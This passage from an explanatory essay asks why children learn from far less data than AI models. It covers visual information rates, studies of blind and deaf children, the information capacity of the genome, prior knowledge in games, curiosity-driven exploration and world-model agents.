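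But the figure of 10 bits a second may leave out much of what people learn from seeing. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. Pressing a key slightly harder doesn't change what a typist writes, so the figure excludes the extra force. A child might be learning from many sights that don't immediately affect what she does.

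Zheng and Meister reply that this kind of learning may involve surprisingly little information. They discuss experiments in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. If a kitten learned that lines lay within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, it gained log₂(180/40), or about two bits. That calculation works for one simple fact about the environment, but learning what cups, faces and staircases look like from different angles must take far more, and nobody has measured how much.

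Most of what reaches the eyes is also repetitive. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen gives the example of staring at a computer screen, where each moment looks almost exactly like the last. He points out that a few hundred or a few thousand tokens can represent the useful content of an image, and that training on images has not much changed how fast language models improve with more data.

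LeCun's own research gives another reason not to count bytes. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) explains that systems trained to predict every pixel of a video do badly because much of the detail is unpredictable. When a camera pans across a room, for example, even a system that understands the scene can't predict the texture of a carpet that has not yet come into view. LeCun's solution is to train a network to ignore such details and predict only a more abstract description of the scene. If people learn from sight this way, a child's advantage over a model lies in what she extracts from the data, and the number of bytes entering her eyes is a poor measure of that advantage.

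### Growing up without sight or hearing

Blind people provide the most direct evidence of how much visual data matter. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, estimates that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the sensory data reaching the brain, though he notes that people disagree about how to calculate this. If human intelligence depended on the amount of sensory data, blindness from birth should severely impair it. *The data black hole at the center of AI* makes the same argument about blind and deaf people, who Patel says have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

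Tests of blind children broadly support him, but the results vary with the skill. *Does Blindness Boost Working Memory?* compares blind, visually impaired and sighted students in South Africa and Austria. On an IQ-style scale, the blind students averaged 119 for working memory and the sighted students 105. For verbal comprehension, the blind students averaged 83 and the sighted students 95. Most of the advantage in working memory came from the South African students. *Impact of visual impairment severity on working memory and executive function* reports no significant difference in working memory between children with more and less severe impairments.

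That study also found lower verbal comprehension among the children with more severe impairments. But in *Early visual deprivation disrupts the mental representation of numbers*, 21 blind and partially sighted children averaged 108 for verbal comprehension, well within the normal range. The researchers had excluded children with any other sensory or cognitive disability, which may explain why this small group did better than the others.

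Blindness also affects some abilities that seem to have little to do with vision. In *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave false-belief tests to children aged 7 to 10. The 23 totally blind children scored lower than the sighted ones, and the difference depended on verbal ability. Blind children can't see where someone is looking or that they look puzzled, so they may need to learn more about other people's thoughts from conversation.

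Some of these differences may be delays. *To see or not to see* cites evidence that blind children's cognitive development can lag by up to two years. *Adults' spatial scaling of tactile maps* describes earlier research in which people blind from birth or early childhood generally did as well as sighted people on spatial tasks, usually by using words or movement instead of mental images. So sight seems to make some things quicker to learn, but people can usually learn them in other ways.

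This is strong evidence against explaining human learning by the number of bits that reach the eyes. But like blind people's knowledge of appearance, it doesn't show that people could learn without any senses. People may learn many of the same facts about objects through touch and hearing as through sight, even if those senses carry far fewer bits. Byrnes also applies his argument to deafblind people, but they still learn through touch and movement. Helen Keller, the best-known example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

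The shortage of words looks even more puzzling in deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading. They can't overhear other people, and they must look at a signer to follow the conversation. Patel concludes that they take in far fewer than 200 million words by adulthood and still develop full general intelligence. Children do need some language early on, however. Fedorenko and colleagues reported that deaf children who spend years with little or no language suffer harm to many aspects of their cognition. Going without language may do more general harm than blindness.

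### What a genome can hold

Another reply is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. On this view, children need few words because they are born with a nearly trained brain that experience only has to adjust.

Patel's comparison of the genome with the brain's synapses was already evidence against this, and his figure of 3 gigabytes is probably too generous. He seems to have counted a byte for each of the genome's three billion or so bases, but each base is one of four chemical letters, so it takes only two bits. Zheng and Meister calculate that even if every base independently controlled some feature of the brain's wiring, the genome could contribute at most about 0.8 gigabytes, or one bit for roughly every 17,000 synapses.

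Genes can still shape many connections, because the same instructions apply in many places. The human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and each type follows the same wiring rules throughout the retina. Changing a single gene can alter the connections at thousands of points. Evolution could therefore have supplied a good design for seeing without specifying each synapse. Credit cards and the meanings of English words are too recent for evolution to have supplied knowledge of them.

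A small amount of built-in structure can also make language easier to learn. In 2026, Lee and colleagues first trained language models on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so the model had to work out the rule to predict what came next. After 160 million tokens of these patterns, models learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than models trained from scratch. The patterns also prepared models better than ten times as much web text did.

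A short program can generate such patterns, so the experiment shows that useful preparation for language doesn't have to contain any language or take up much storage. It doesn't show that evolution prepared the brain in a similar way, and the gain was much too small to explain why a model needs tens of thousands of times as many words as a person.

Genes could also determine what a learner tries to achieve. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, whom Patel interviewed, argues that the more important product of evolution was the brain's loss functions, the goals that guide its learning. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for approval make some experiences matter more to a child than others. Pretraining gives a language model no such guidance, so a surprising token in a shopping list affects the loss as much as an equally surprising one in a warning about poison.

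Reinforcement learning in video games offers some support for this idea. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, players must explore for a long time before they score, so programs that learned only from the score used to fail. Agent57, a DeepMind system that also rewarded itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on this and 56 other Atari games. This curiosity helped it learn what to do, but it still needed far more practice than a person does.

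Branwen doubts that evolution found a uniquely good way to learn. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that resemble what neurons might do, but none has clearly outperformed backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's parameters. He also points out that the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain, with no obvious new mechanism. The brain may use a better rule that researchers haven't found, but there is little direct evidence of one so far.

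### Knowledge that people bring to a new task

Prior knowledge, whatever its origin, makes people look like fast learners. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues measured its importance by changing the appearance of a simple video game in which players climb ladders, avoid dangers and collect a key. The changes kept the task the same but removed clues that people normally use. In some versions, plain blocks replaced the recognisable objects, background patterns hid which surfaces a player could climb, or objects that worked alike no longer looked alike. Another version turned the game on its side, so that gravity seemed to pull sideways.

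When the researchers hid the main clues about objects all at once, the time people needed to finish the game rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising which moves worked. A reinforcement-learning agent tested on a smaller, related game was largely unaffected when the objects lost their familiar appearance, because it had no prior knowledge of things like ladders and keys.

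Much of people's apparent speed at such games therefore comes from what they had already learned. But even the hardest version left them with some advantages, such as the expectation that objects continue to exist and that actions have effects. Twenty minutes is also only a sixth of the two hours that researchers allow agents in a standard test of fast learning. The experiment shows that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but not that an artificial network with the same knowledge would learn as fast as a person.

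A program from 2021 came close to such a test. Its designers gave it general ideas about objects, physics, goals and other agents, and it learned Atari-style games with nearly as little practice as people need. This suggests that a fairly ordinary learning method may be enough if the learner starts with the right ideas. Byrnes objects that the program was not a deep neural network, so it is weak evidence about what deep networks could do. The program's designers also supplied by hand the ideas that a child gets from evolution or experience.

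Learning to drive raises the same difficulty. A teenager may need only about 20 hours of practice, but has already spent 16 years moving around, watching traffic and learning what pedestrians do. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 93,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its self-driving system switched on. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 400 million hours, or more than 4,000 times the teenager's waking life. Waymo's 200 million miles on public roads come to 8 million hours at the same speed, only about 86 times the teenager's waking life, though Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles.

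The limited memory of car computers explains part of the difference. A current Tesla computer has 16 gigabytes, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters, so its network may need more examples than a larger one would. The gap remains even when we count all 93,000 of the teenager's hours, though hardly any of them involved driving.

Language models do better when the comparison starts after pretraining. In MTOB, a test that Tanzer and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model must use one grammar book to translate a language it doesn't know. The book is in the prompt, so the model's parameters don't change. Branwen includes this among several comparisons in which networks seem to learn from little data about as well as people do.

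The model's task resembles that of a linguist consulting a grammar book. Both have already learned what a verb is and how languages tend to differ. The comparison suggests that a trained model can make good use of new information, but it doesn't explain why the model needed trillions of tokens to become able to do so. A child who has encountered fewer than 100 million words can know enough to study such a book.

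### Choosing what to learn

A learner who chooses their own examples may need far fewer of them. Suppose a child wants to know how much weight a toy bridge will hold, which is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 grams. If she tries 500 grams and keeps halving the remaining range, she will find the answer to the nearest gram in about ten tests. If someone else picks the weights at random, she may need a thousand tests or more. A language model in pretraining is like the child whose weights are picked for her, because it can't choose the next text it trains on according to what it hasn't yet learned.

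Babies seem to experiment in this way. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes eight-month-olds in high chairs who throw toy after toy on the floor and watch them fall. By ten months they expect objects to fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't. LeCun defines a form of curiosity as taking an action because its result is uncertain, and correcting one's expectations if they are wrong. A child who does this learns more from each toy than she would by watching toys that someone else chose to drop.

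Branwen accepts that well-chosen examples could in theory explain the whole gap between people and models, but doubts that children choose them well. Children may watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore a new game or computer almost at random. When his family got its first *Mario* game, he spent weeks making the character jump into the first pit because he enjoyed the sound. An adult with a plan would have learned the game much faster.

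Neither LeCun's description of babies nor Branwen's description of childhood comes from a controlled study, and both could be accurate. A child might choose informative actions when learning about gravity and waste plenty of time on other things. Children have limited control over the language they hear. They can ask what a word means, but other people choose most of the sentences they hear in their first few years.

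### Practising in the imagination

People can also learn from events they only imagine. Someone preparing for a difficult conversation may imagine several ways it could go, and so learn more from a few real conversations. An artificial agent can do something similar if it learns a world model, a network that predicts what would happen after each possible action.

Dreamer 4, introduced by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap in 2025, learned a simulation of the game *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised entirely inside this simulation and became the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game without playing the game itself during training. Earlier agents trained on 100 times as much data did substantially worse. Dreamer 4 also learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included keyboard and mouse records.

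EfficientZero V2 (Wang et al., 2024) plans ahead with a learned model and replays past experiences to learn more from them. After about two hours of play per game, its average score on 26 Atari games was 2.43 times the human benchmark, but a few enormous scores raised this average, and the agent beat people on only 15 of the games. In *Private Eye*, where players have to search for a long time between rewards, it scored 100 points compared with 70,000 for people, evidently because imagined practice doesn't help much when an agent doesn't know what to look for.

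A comparable method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, can extract more from text. A model learns to write one document from another on a similar subject, then generates new documents for further training. On a set of questions, this gave up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought. Finding related documents and generating new ones takes extra computation.

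Byrnes doubts that such methods resemble what people do. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess and similar games, learned by playing 40 million games against itself. Byrnes argues that those 40 million games would remain an important fact about how it learned even if the program had imagined nearly all of them and needed only a handful of real ones. A person who imagined one game a minute without stopping would need 76 years to get through that many. People also pay less attention to their surroundings while they imagine things, so they take in less new experience during mental practice.

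The brain might practise much faster than this without our noticing, for example when it replays recent events during rest or sleep. Byrnes finds it implausible that unconscious simulation could be fast enough to make up the difference. Conscious thought certainly seems too slow. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time, although examining thousands at once would give them a huge advantage. Imagination probably helps people learn from less experience, but they must also learn more from each imagined event than current agents do.

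### Whether a gap remains

Together, these explanations might account for the whole gap, and some of Byrnes's opponents believe they do. In their view, the most dramatic comparisons compare an experienced person to an untrained network, a child with several senses to a text-only model, or a large brain to a small computer in a car. Familiar methods such as world models, replay, larger networks and training on several kinds of data could close the remaining gap. Most of these methods would use more computation but less data.

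Byrnes thinks the brain uses a learning method nobody has discovered yet. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. He bases this guess mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain performs, so evidence about how many words people need can't settle whether he is right. His opponents think training would take at least a thousand times as much computation as such a card could provide.

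People have years of experience before they learn to drive, so Byrnes makes the comparison fairer by imagining a general-purpose network that spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then gets 30 hours of practice in a real car. He argues that if any existing method could learn to drive this way, companies would have used it, because it would be far easier than what they have done. One reply is that such a network would be too large for a car's computer. Byrnes doubts that size or cost is the only obstacle, and his opponents admit that some ideas are still missing, especially about how a system could keep learning from new experience.

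Patel puts more weight on what happens after pretraining. Even if a model needs trillions of tokens to catch up with evolution and childhood, it should then learn new skills as quickly as an educated adult. Developers hire hundreds of experts to teach models a single office skill, which suggests that it doesn't. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. Similarly, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but AI systems still can't do complex, open-ended work with one after millions of hours of demonstrations.

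A model can read the documentation for an unfamiliar programming tool and use the tool correctly straight away, but it retains what it learned only while the text stays in its context window. Training on experts' examples changes the model's parameters, so it keeps the skill. People who disagree about whether models learn quickly or slowly are therefore often talking about different processes. A person does both kinds of learning with the same brain, and can still use the tool the following month.

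Patel's evidence comes mainly from how companies train their models, which doesn't show the smallest number of examples that would work. A company that wants its model to handle millions of customers' documents reliably may pay for far more examples than the model needs to learn the basic skill. But LeCun, in his conversation with Manyika, describes a pattern that such caution doesn't easily explain. Developers train models on the common questions, and a model that had seemed impressive can then fail at something very basic because its training didn't cover that form of the question. If the examples had taught a general skill, unfamiliar wording should matter much less.
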